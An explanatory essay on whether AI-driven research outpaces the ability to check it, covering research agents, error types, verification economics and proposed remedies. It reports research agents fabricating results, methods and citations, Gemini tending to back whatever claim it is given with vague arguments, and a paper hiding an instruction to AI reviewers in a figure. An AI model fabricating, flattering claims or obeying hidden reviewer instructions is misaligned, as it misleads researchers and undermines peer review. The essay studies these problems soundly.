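# Does faster automated research outrun its own error checking?

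## What counts as an error, a check and a limit on progress

Automated research is research in which AI systems do steps that scientists used to do themselves, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, proving theorems and drafting papers. A research agent is an AI system that does one or more of these steps and chooses its own next action. AI systems now produce research quickly. On October 6, 2026, for example, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some of what such systems produce is wrong, and finding the errors takes time and skill. Researchers disagree about how much this checking limits the gains from faster research.

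A claim is any result that someone puts forward for others to use, such as a finding, a theorem, a program or a citation. A check is any test of whether a claim is right, by a person, a program, an AI system or an experiment. A field's checking capacity is the number of claims it can check to a given standard in a given time.

### One claim from hypothesis to use

Suppose the claim is that a small change to a training method makes a language model more accurate. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of research agents that takes such claims from idea to finished paper without human help, and lists the checks at each stage. The stages are close enough to a human laboratory's that this section can follow them.

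At the start the claim is only a hypothesis, and checking it takes little effort. A literature search may show that someone has already tried the change, or a sceptical colleague may point out why it cannot work. In FARS, one agent argues against candidate ideas, and another accepts the written proposal, rejects it or sends it back. Neither agent can establish whether a plausible idea is true, because only the experiment tests that.

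The next things to check are the plan and the experiment. A reviewer who reads the plan can find an unfair comparison before anyone pays for the computing. Once code exists, a reviewer can compare it with the plan, and automatic tests can catch crashes and missing output. In FARS, a separate agent compares each execution plan with the proposal. A fixed program also looks for incomplete results, but a complete results file can still contain numbers from the wrong calculation.

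If the claim were a theorem, it would be supported by a proof instead of an experiment, and checking it would mean going through the proof step by step. A specialist can do this, and so can a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Checking is hard without a proof assistant, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is difficult to establish for research-level problems without expert review. Other fields have their own tests. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright lists mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments for physics, laboratory work for biology, and clinical trials for medicine.

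Writing up the results can introduce new errors. An author can copy a number wrongly, cite a source that does not exist, or draw a conclusion wider than the data. FARS compares the numbers in its drafts with the saved results, looks up references and searches for overstatement, but these checks miss some errors. Tang and colleagues gave volunteer reviewers the code, logs and raw output behind the papers. Of the 282 reviews returned, 22 described methods or comparison systems that the agents had made up, 21 described fabricated results and 16 described invented citations.

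Those reviewers had more information than most. An ordinary journal referee often sees only the text, which is enough to spot a gap in the reasoning or a missing comparison but seldom enough to spot code that computes something other than what the paper describes. Authors can also try to manipulate the review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a round-up of cases, includes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph.

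The last check is use, when other people try to build on a claim or examine it more closely than the referees did. Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, noticed that an April 2026 survey paper on AI and confidence at work had a chart whose bars did not match their labels. The journal later retracted the paper when its author would not share the data, Retraction Watch reports. This check can be slow. A May 2025 paper claiming that ChatGPT improves student learning had gathered hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

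### Kinds of error

A false finding is a wrong conclusion about the world, and it can happen even if no one made a mistake. In the running example, the altered training method might have won because of a lucky random starting point, and its advantage would disappear over ten more runs.

An argument is invalid if its conclusion does not follow from its premises. The conclusion is then unproved but not necessarily false, and repairing the argument sometimes proves it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their October release because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs.

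A program can also fail to do what its paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines this as a conflict between text and code serious enough that the code does not faithfully reproduce the reported method. It excludes ordinary bugs and trivial details. In one example, the paper describes multiplying a layer's values by one computed quantity and adding another, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1. The reported accuracy may be real, but a reader who rebuilds the method from the text will build something different and may credit the gain to the wrong cause.

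An invented source is a citation to a work that does not exist. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences and found invented sources in every 2025 volume and none of the 2021 volumes. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 invented sources in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Two thirds were entirely fabricated, and 29 carried the identifier of a real but unrelated paper, so a referee who checked only whether the link worked would have passed them.

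Reporting a correct result as something stronger is also an error. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances and wrote that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Mathematicians traced key steps in two of the proofs to papers from 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI changed the wording, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The complaint was about credit and novelty, not whether the theorems were correct. In experimental work this error is usually more mundane, such as calling a method a general improvement in the abstract when it won on two datasets.

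An error in a paper does not always invalidate its main claim. The journal *Science* issued a formal warning about a 2024 study in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, after the authors found inconsistencies in their dataset. They report that the finding held up in a reanalysis. The number of papers with errors can therefore differ greatly from the number whose main claims are false.

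### Validity, novelty and importance

A claim can be free of all these errors and still be worth little. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, separates validity (whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim) from novelty (whether the field already knew it) and significance (whether it matters, and to whom). Ma argues that an expert can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract and a figure, but checking validity requires identifying the central claims, finding the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the support holds. Every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work.

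Even with tools that test validity, editors still have to judge whether a paper is important. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal as an institution that sells technical validation and an endorsement of significance together. A surge in submissions may consist mostly of flawed papers or mostly of sound but trivial ones. The trivial ones pass every validity test and editors still have to deal with them, so a journal that receives mostly trivial papers gains more from help in choosing what to read than from a better error detector.

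### Measures and methods of checking

Recall is the share of real errors that a check finds, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Bichler and Gopal cite a trial in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. Counting by draft, recall was 69%, and precision was 52% because 11 of the 21 flagged drafts were flawed.

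Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same referees read 160 drafts of which only 16 are flawed. At the same rates, they would flag 11 flawed drafts and 90 sound ones. Their precision would drop to about 11% with no change in their skill. By contrast, the best AI models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of real mismatches between paper and code, though most of what they reported was right.

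Scientists have used "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, but the usual definitions now follow *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies. Reproduction means rerunning a study's code on its original data to see whether the numbers match. For example, a second team downloads the files for the language-model experiment and gets the same accuracy. Replication means repeating the study with new data to see whether the finding holds. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) reported a large replication effort in which 151 of 274 claims held up.

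Reproduction is a weaker test of truth than replication, because rerunning the code repeats any mistake in it. It does catch wrongly copied numbers and missing steps, but only if researchers have shared their files. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* reports that most social scientists do not. Replication can expose a false finding that reproduction would confirm. But the National Academies stress that a single replication neither proves nor refutes a claim, since its result may be due to chance or to a difference between the studies that nobody noticed.

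Triage is choosing which claims to check first, or at all. A journal editor does this when rejecting one paper unread, sending another to referees and accepting a third from a famous laboratory without review. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, expresses this choice as a formula. Let p be the chance that a paper is right, judged by its author's reputation, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c what the reader gives up to run a check that always gives the right answer. Ignoring the paper yields nothing. Trusting it yields pV − (1 − p)D on average, and checking it first yields pV − c. Checking is the best choice only when pV and (1 − p)D are both at least c. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.3, a sensible reader ignores papers with p below 0.3, trusts those at 0.85 or above, and checks the ones between. If c rises to 0.6, only papers with p between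 0.6 and 0.7 are worth checking. Readers who are short of time therefore check fewer papers, ignoring more of those by unknown authors and trusting more of those by established ones.

### Why the cost of a plausible paper acted as a filter

Until recently, many worthless papers were never written because they took too much work. To produce a paper that looked like real research, a person had to know the field, gather data, analyse it and write it up, which took months. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calls a coherent manuscript a weak signal of effort and selectivity, and "weak" seems right, given how many bad papers got through.

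*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models researchers who know how good their own work is and an editor who sees only a submission's scope, meaning how much it attempts. Ambitious work takes more effort for weak researchers than for strong ones, so the editor can infer something about quality from scope. When AI makes ambitious-looking work easy for everybody, weak researchers can imitate strong ones and the editor can infer less. Achim cites some direct evidence from a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues. More sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts written without AI help, but a lower chance among those written with it.

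Research has become much cheaper to produce. FARS produced 166 papers, one every two and a half hours, at about $1,120 each. OpenAI put the total computing bill for its ten August results at $2,000. Ma argues that the cost of checking has not fallen to match, and that the old filters depended on the ratio between the two costs. The claim about checking costs is less secure, because AI can also check papers. In Kuhle's model, the outcome depends on which AI reduces faster, the attention needed to check a paper or the cost of writing one. If the attention needed falls faster, readers check a wider range of authors than before.

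### Three questions, and three possible effects

The worry that research outruns its checking bundles together three questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Do unchecked claims pile up?
2. Does a larger share of accepted claims turn out false?
3. Does useful progress level off or fall?

The pile-up is the easiest to observe. According to publishers' figures collected by Achim, submissions to Elsevier's journals rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%. By comparison, scientific publishing grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. In one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. If the number of papers grows k-fold and total reviewing time stays fixed, each paper gets about 1/k of the reviewing time it used to get.

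A growing pile of unchecked claims doesn't by itself show whether more errors get through or whether progress slows. In a hypothetical field, researchers put forward 1,000 claims a year, 30% of them false, and can check 500 with perfect accuracy. AI then raises output to 10,000 claims a year, with the same share false, while checking capacity doubles to 1,000. The number of claims left unchecked each year rises from 500 to 9,000. If researchers use only claims that have passed a check, no false claims get through in either year, and the supply of usable true claims doubles from 350 to 700.

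If the same researchers also use unchecked claims, the false share of the claims in use rises from 18% to 28%, while the number of true ones rises from 700 to 7,000. Whether the field is better off depends on how much harm a false claim does. If it does as much harm as a true one does good, the net gain grows almost eightfold, but if it does three times as much harm, the field ends up worse off than before.

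A low error rate also does not guarantee progress. In Bichler and Gopal's model, the average quality of published papers can rise while the total amount of substantive work falls, because fewer good authors take part.

Useful progress is the growth in correct results that people can build on. Errors act as a tax on it if progress still rises but more slowly than output. They set a limit if progress stops rising however much output grows, and they cause a decline if progress falls below its earlier level. A survey that Achim cites gives a small example of a tax. Among scientists who reported saving time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. They still saved time overall, but less than the raw speed would suggest. Achim's model yields a limit and, under some conditions, a decline, even with an editor who makes the best possible use of reviewers'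 time. This result depends on quality being hidden. If the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge, and might increase it.

Errors can waste so much work that they effectively limit progress. If output grows tenfold but nine tenths of it is lost to errors, useful progress is no faster than before.

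## The view that checking sets the limit

Many researchers now expect checking, rather than discovery, to determine how fast science advances. *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, took this "verification bottleneck" as its subject. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a widening gap, in most disciplines, between proposing ideas and testing them. In one of its examples, the microbiologist José Penadés described an unpublished problem about antibiotic resistance to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's research agent. Within two days the agent returned five ranked explanations. The first was the hypothesis that Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working to prove, though the evidence for it came from the laboratory rather than the agent.

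### Cost per paper, times the number of papers

Ma makes the fullest case that the scientific record is threatened because research takes less effort to write up than to check. Ma considers how this gap affects a whole field.

The total time needed for checking is the time per paper multiplied by the number of papers, and a field can keep its literature reliable only while its members can spare that much time. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year and each takes ten hours to check, so checking takes 10,000 hours. If output rises to 5,000 papers, the field needs 50,000 hours, or checkers who work five times as fast. Ma adds that every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the check. Twenty readers who each check the same paper spend 200 hours on it.

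The second multiplication applies only when readers cannot rely on each other's checks. If one trustworthy reviewer published exactly what they had checked, the other 19 could save most of their time. Anyone can easily rerun a computer-checked proof. For an ordinary paper, readers rarely know which steps the referees checked, so Ma's point holds for most of the literature.

### Would better AI solve the problem?

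Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI would be enough. One is that careless or dishonest authors do not have to use the best systems. Paper mills, businesses that sell worthless papers to people who need publications, profit from anything that gets past a referee, so they could keep using less reliable models even when better ones are available.

This is true of the systems that write papers, but a journal can run the best available checker on every submission, whichever system wrote it. Careless authors therefore remain a serious problem only if good checkers stay expensive or easy to fool. Authors can also run a checker themselves and revise until the paper passes. This makes them repair the mathematics if the checker tests it, but a checker that mostly responds to fluent prose lets them pass by improving only the writing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks checks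 by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and whether an agent can pass without being right. It puts formal proof at the top and a language model judging its own output at the bottom. According to the survey, most research agents work in fields with weak checks. Ma's worry about careless authors is most justified in those fields.

Ma's other reason is that production scales more easily than checking. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone has to apply a better checker to each one. Ma also argues that checking a complex claim is harder to divide among many workers at once.

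The first part of this argument is weak when the checker is an AI system. If 1,000 copies of a model can write 1,000 papers at once, 1,000 copies of a checker can read them at once. But the imbalance is real wherever a check needs a human expert, because experts can't be copied.

The work of checking a single paper is harder to divide, because a reviewer may need to follow the whole argument. But Ma describes how Terence Tao and collaborators formalized a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture by splitting it into small statements. Many contributors, including non-experts, could each work on one statement without understanding the entire proof. Ma's remedy, described below, relies on the same kind of division.

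Laboratory work gives Ma better support. Google DeepMind points out that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. If a test takes four weeks, a thousand laboratory benches working in parallel can complete 13,000 tests a year. But if each test depends on the result of the last, a line of research can advance only 13 steps a year, however many benches there are.

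Producing an honest experimental paper already requires running an experiment, though, and repeating it may take about as much work. The imbalance is greatest for untested hypotheses and fabricated results, which take almost no work to produce. Better hypotheses can also reduce the number of tests needed, as a case described by DeepMind illustrates. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate.

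Ma also cites two 2024 studies in which language models failed to examine their own expert-level output critically, or to find errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. Those studies predate DeepMind's Aletheia, which pairs a proof generator with a checker that returns flawed proofs for revision. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge within a week. Outside mathematics, Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, argues that coding agents have made it trivial to rerun a paper's analysis and try reasonable variations when the data are public. So Ma's claim that production scales better than checking holds for checks that need scarce experts or slow experiments, but not for checking in general.

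### More papers without matching progress

If checking and attention already limit science, output should have grown faster than progress even before AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that it had. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 12 years. Research spending by the seven largest national funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021. Yet by the available measures, progress has been constant or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox, and compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

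They offer five lines of evidence:

- "Disruptive" papers, which displace the work they build on, make up a shrinking share of the literature.
- The number of distinct phrases in paper titles stopped growing in the early 2000s and has since fallen.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the growth in funding.
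- The share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.
- Economists find that output per researcher has declined in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

The main objection is that progress has no agreed unit, so each of these measures is a proxy. The first study counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources, and changes in citation habits could affect that count. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is not disruptive by this measure. The longer wait for Nobel prizes could mean that committees take longer to recognise discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the proxies are flawed. They think progress has clearly slowed relative to the people and money going in, but are less sure about total progress.

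Even if progress has been flat, inadequate checking may not be the reason. Discoveries might be getting harder to make, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown within fields, because new fields keep opening up easier problems. They put more weight on limited attention. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when a field publishes more, they rely on already famous work and overlook new ideas. This could happen even if every paper were correct. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, also expects attention to become a bottleneck, along with adjudication (deciding which claims to accept). The paradox is therefore better evidence of limited attention than of inadequate checking.

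Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that errors from AI can slow science, because researchers waste time when they build on flawed papers. Machine-learning mistakes had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. The argument is plausible, but a count of flawed papers doesn't show how much progress was lost. A commenter also objected that the essay concerns AI like that of July 2025, while the leaders it responds to were predicting what much stronger systems would do. OpenAI's mathematics releases have since strengthened that objection.

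### When repetition looks like evidence

An unchecked claim can also become harder to correct as it spreads. In *When Errors Become Consensus*, Hu (2026) uses the term "synthetic consensus" for claims that look credible mainly because people and machines keep repeating them. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, sets three conditions for it: people reuse the claim without re-examining the evidence, the claim appears in several kinds of source (such as papers, textbooks and AI systems), and each reuse makes it look better established.

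Hu's clearest example is a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with a chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, researchers found that more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other works had still cited it positively, almost always without mentioning the retraction. Thousands of other articles cited those works. So a field may keep relying on a result even after finding the error in it.

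AI could worsen this by restating claims in many new summaries that add no evidence. A reader who finds the same claim in ten summaries may think it has ten sources. But the omega-3 case shows that corrections spread poorly even before generative AI, and it does not measure how much AI adds to the problem. Hu also cites research on a separate problem, in which models trained indiscriminately on AI-generated text lost rare features of the original data. Hu proposes better systems for passing corrections on to databases, textbooks and AI models, and notes that retraction databases exist but few downstream systems use them well.

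### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by asking what stays scarce when production becomes cheap. They model the whole economy, with research as one case. In their model, the cost of checking a task is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is an expert's pay, *t* is the time until the outcome is known, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but an investment may take years to fail, so someone has to bear the risk for much longer.

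Work by AI agents counts as useful only if it costs less than human work and a person can check it within the available budget. If agents do *L* units of work and a share *s* of it meets both conditions, the useful work is *sL*. The rest consumes resources and may do hidden damage. Catalini and colleagues conclude that economic value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth."

The formula alone does not cap useful work. If *s*, the useful share, is 40% and agents do 1,000 units of work, 400 are useful. If they do 10,000 units and the share stays the same, 4,000 are useful. Useful work stays at 400 only if the share falls to 4%.

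Catalini and colleagues give several reasons why the share might fall. Automation removes the junior jobs in which future experts learn, and the supply of expert time grows slowly. AI checkers may miss the same errors as the AI systems they check, so the share of reliable work can look stable while it is falling. The formal model includes the loss of experience, but the paper only sketches the other effects. The model also assigns no value to unchecked work that happens to be right, which makes a cap more likely. Catalini and colleagues treat mathematical proofs and protein folding as exceptions, because checking an answer there is much easier than finding one.

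In Achim's model, the limit arises because editors treat a paper's ambition as a sign of its quality. As AI makes ambitious papers easier to produce, editors have to demand more ambition to deter weak researchers, and eventually each hour of reviewing yields less verified knowledge. Reviewers also stop volunteering more time, and may volunteer less. Better checking technology and more informative preliminary screening ease the problem, so even in this model the limit depends on how checking develops.

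Journals could also fail more suddenly. *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, models how extra submissions overload reviewers, which makes their decisions less accurate and publishing less valuable. In Bichler and Gopal's model, accepting worthless papers makes a journal's endorsement less valuable, so good authors have less reason to submit. Beyond a certain volume of worthless papers, participation collapses instead of shrinking gradually. Bichler and Gopal also analyse conference reviews, but those data do not test what happens when papers become easier to produce.

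A scarce human input does not always cap the gains from AI. In the model in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), some research tasks require human judgement, but better AI still raises productivity substantially. The gains are larger when a greater share of scientists are expert in using AI.

### Blueprints and triage

Ma proposes making papers easier to check. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim, but much of this structure is not explicit in prose, so every reviewer has to reconstruct it. Each paper would come with a "blueprint" that records its argument as a network, with links showing how claims, evidence, assumptions and other elements are related.

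For a new training method, the central claim might be that the method improves accuracy. That claim would link to the results of ten runs and to the assumption that the older method was tuned just as carefully. One reviewer could check the runs while another examined the tuning. Reviewers would attach any doubt to the claim concerned, and the author would have to answer it there. Simple software rules can flag an unsupported claim or a circular argument, but they cannot determine whether the evidence is any good.

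Ma has built a working prototype, but nobody has shown that blueprints save reviewers time or help them find more errors. Ma calls the benefit a hypothesis and suggests testing it by comparing how well reviewers find errors in ordinary papers and in blueprints. The precedent in mathematics is encouraging but limited, because Lean can check whether each step of a proof is correct and no program can do this for most research. Earlier attempts at structured papers stalled because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma hopes AI agents will now do much of that work, but concedes that they could also produce plausible blueprints for false results.

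Others would focus on choosing what to check. A paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, *The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, cites a finding that current AI catches only 21% of errors in manuscripts. It proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims need checking first. Each claim would carry a status based on how deeply it had been checked. The paper does not report a trial of this framework.

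*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) mathematically analyses the basic arrangement, in which a quick, unreliable screen covers many claims and careful verification covers a few. Anomaly detection flags results that depart from expected patterns, so it may flag a real breakthrough and miss an error that looks ordinary. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) therefore proposes that people inspect random samples as well as flagged results, and review high-stakes claims in full. If reviewers check 100 of 10,000 unflagged claims at random and find eight errors, they can estimate that about 800 of the 10,000 are wrong, although they still don't know which.

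Prediction markets have the best record of these methods. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if, for example, a study replicates, and the price serves as an estimate of that probability. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), human markets have predicted which experiments would replicate, though bias, cost and low participation limit their use. The paper suggests that AI traders could sort through millions of hypotheses, but this is still a proposal, and traders might manipulate the prices.

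An ordinary market also needs an outcome that becomes known on a fixed date to settle its bets, as Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets*, so researchers would still have to replicate some of the studies. Their alternative pays traders for submitting evidence and can use that evidence to settle a bet if no outside result arrives. They prove that the operator's losses are bounded, but they propose using a language model to judge the evidence, so the market's reliability would depend partly on how well AI can check claims.

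## The view that checking speeds up with discovery

Other researchers expect checking to speed up along with discovery. They point out that testing an answer is often easier than finding one. They also expect AI systems to do much of the testing, so a field with more papers would also have more reviewers.

### Easy, moderate and hard checks

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls the gap in difficulty between solving a problem and testing a solution the asymmetry of verification. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the 23rd prime number, 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is practically impossible but the check is still quick. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation /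 verification costs*, explains that internet security depends on this, and concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable where checking its answers is much easier than producing them.

For some research problems, checking can speed up with discovery. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, implies that polynomial formulas that pass a certain determinant test never give the same output for two different inputs. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model helped produce a counterexample in three variables. According to *Verification Is the Real Capability* (2026), readers could confirm it by calculating the determinant and then checking that the different inputs gave the same output.

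A program that merges two survey files and removes duplicate respondents is moderately hard to check. The reviewer has to work out how it matches people, which copy it keeps and what it does with blanks. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. But if someone first prepares small files for which the right output is known, reviewers can test any number of such programs in seconds. Preparing the files takes work, so it is worthwhile mainly when many people submit programs for the same task.

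Wei uses a new diet as an example of a claim that is hard to check. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people would take years. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are also harder to test than to invent.

### Where errors should collect

Wei also argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. This works best when people agree on what counts as a good answer, each check takes seconds and many checks can run at once. The score should also track quality closely and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all these conditions, because the score is the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve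 system tackles such problems by proposing solutions, testing them and building on the best.

Wei predicts that AI will be much better at tasks that are easy to check. If so, errors should become rare in factoring and be concentrated in claims like the one about the diet, where AI would have had the least useful training and readers would be least able to catch its mistakes.

As evidence, Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers seldom build benchmarks from hard-to-check tasks, so this record is little help in judging how AI performs on those. The research group Epoch AI ran a more useful test in November 2026, when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them led its index of AI capabilities.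 That fits Wei's prediction, but real work may differ from benchmarks in other ways, such as how much background a task requires.

### The systems that write papers could review them

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used Google's Gemini models on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. Woodruff and colleagues expect AI to produce too many technical papers for human referees to handle, and conclude that the tools used to write these papers must also help evaluate them.

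In one of their cases, Gemini found a flaw in its own work. A team was using it to extend a theorem about a chain of prediction models, each of which passes its estimate to the next. After several rounds the researchers believed the proof was correct, but they asked Gemini to look for flaws anyway. It found that the proof compared two sets of parameters that covered different input variables. The researchers saw that Gemini's suggested repair would need an unreasonable assumption, so they chose a weaker one and had Gemini prove the theorem from that.

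In another case, Gemini reviewed a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Its instructions were to write a review, check that review for mistaken objections, and then revise it. It found that the paper's definition required a property to hold always, while the construction guaranteed it only with very high probability. The initial human review had missed this flaw, which was fatal to the paper's argument.

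Woodruff and colleagues take this success as proof that AI can already find subtle flaws in advanced work. It is, but one success doesn't show how often AI finds them. They also report that Gemini tends to support whatever claim the prompt presents. When asked to prove a false conjecture, it may cover gaps in the proof with vague arguments, so they recommend asking it to "prove or refute" the claim.

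Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, base their argument on the growing number of papers. They project about 74,000 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2026, up from 45,354 in 2025 and 17,051 in 2020. A person may need days to check the proofs in one paper. Their tool divides a paper into parts, uses more computing power on the difficult ones and combines the results.

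AI reviewing can handle the volume. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) generated a review for each of 22,977 papers at AAAI, another large AI conference, in less than a day and for under $1 a paper. Each paper the FARS research agents wrote cost about $1,120, enough for more than 1,100 such reviews.

But those reviews did not replace any human ones. The conference still needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish four roles for AI: helping authors before they submit, helping human reviewers, writing separate reviews, and running the whole process. They expect the third role to reduce the demand for human reviewing. Helping authors could even make reviewing harder, because a weak paper would no longer have the obvious mistakes that made it easy to spot. AI that helps reviewers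 can raise false objections, which the reviewers then have to check.

### Delivering a proof along with the work

Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI can supply the check itself by delivering a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program does what it should. Users then have to trust the small program that checks the proof, but not the AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar division of labour, in which a person specifies what the code should do and AI writes both the code and the proof.

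The main obstacle has been the labor that formal proof requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI is reducing this labor. De Moura reports that one mathematician and an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem in three weeks, while an earlier effort took dozens of people more than a year. De Moura's slides for a May 2026 talk, *Lean*, describe two mathematicians who solved a $1,000 prize problem and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

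De Moura concludes that once AI can produce proven software as easily as unproven software, checking will speed up development instead of slowing it. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain every item from the input.

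De Moura accepts that writing specifications becomes the hard part, and suggests a shortcut. People and AI first write a simple, slow program that is obviously right. AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This could work for much software, and mathematicians can use Lean for theorems. A proof would not settle whether the bison diet is healthy, but it could show that a program analysing the trial data calculates what it should.

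### Auditing everything already published

Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect that AI systems with enough computing power and access to full texts could soon check the entire scholarly record, including old papers. They predict that such an audit would find some fraud, many more cases of ordinary error, and a lot of work that hardly matters.

Kaurov and Oreskes worry mainly about how people would react to the audit. A company or an anti-science group could run it and present routine mistakes as evidence that science is broken. They want scientists to prepare for the findings or, better, to lead the audit themselves.

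Researchers have already audited easily checked claims on a large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for nonexistent sources among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even these checks can go wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A later version corrected this, attributing the figure to measurement errors. When software extracts references from a PDF, for example, a lost space can make a real identifier look invented.

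Audits of scientific reasoning have had mixed results. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real.

An audit of astrophysics papers went less well. In November 2026, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of the 50,000 papers received only a shallow screening, for problems such as plagiarism, and that the errors came from a closer look at 659. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first was that a paper had wrongly said simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's statement was generous but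 supported by evidence. These few cases don't establish how many of the 872 claims are mistaken, but experts had to spend time correcting the AI.

Earlier models had a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read from eight journals. The number depended much more on the model than on the journal.

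A global audit would need a checker with a very low false alarm rate. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of 2.5 million sound papers, experts would have 25,000 papers to clear, which would take 25,000 hours at an hour each.

### If writing gets cheaper too

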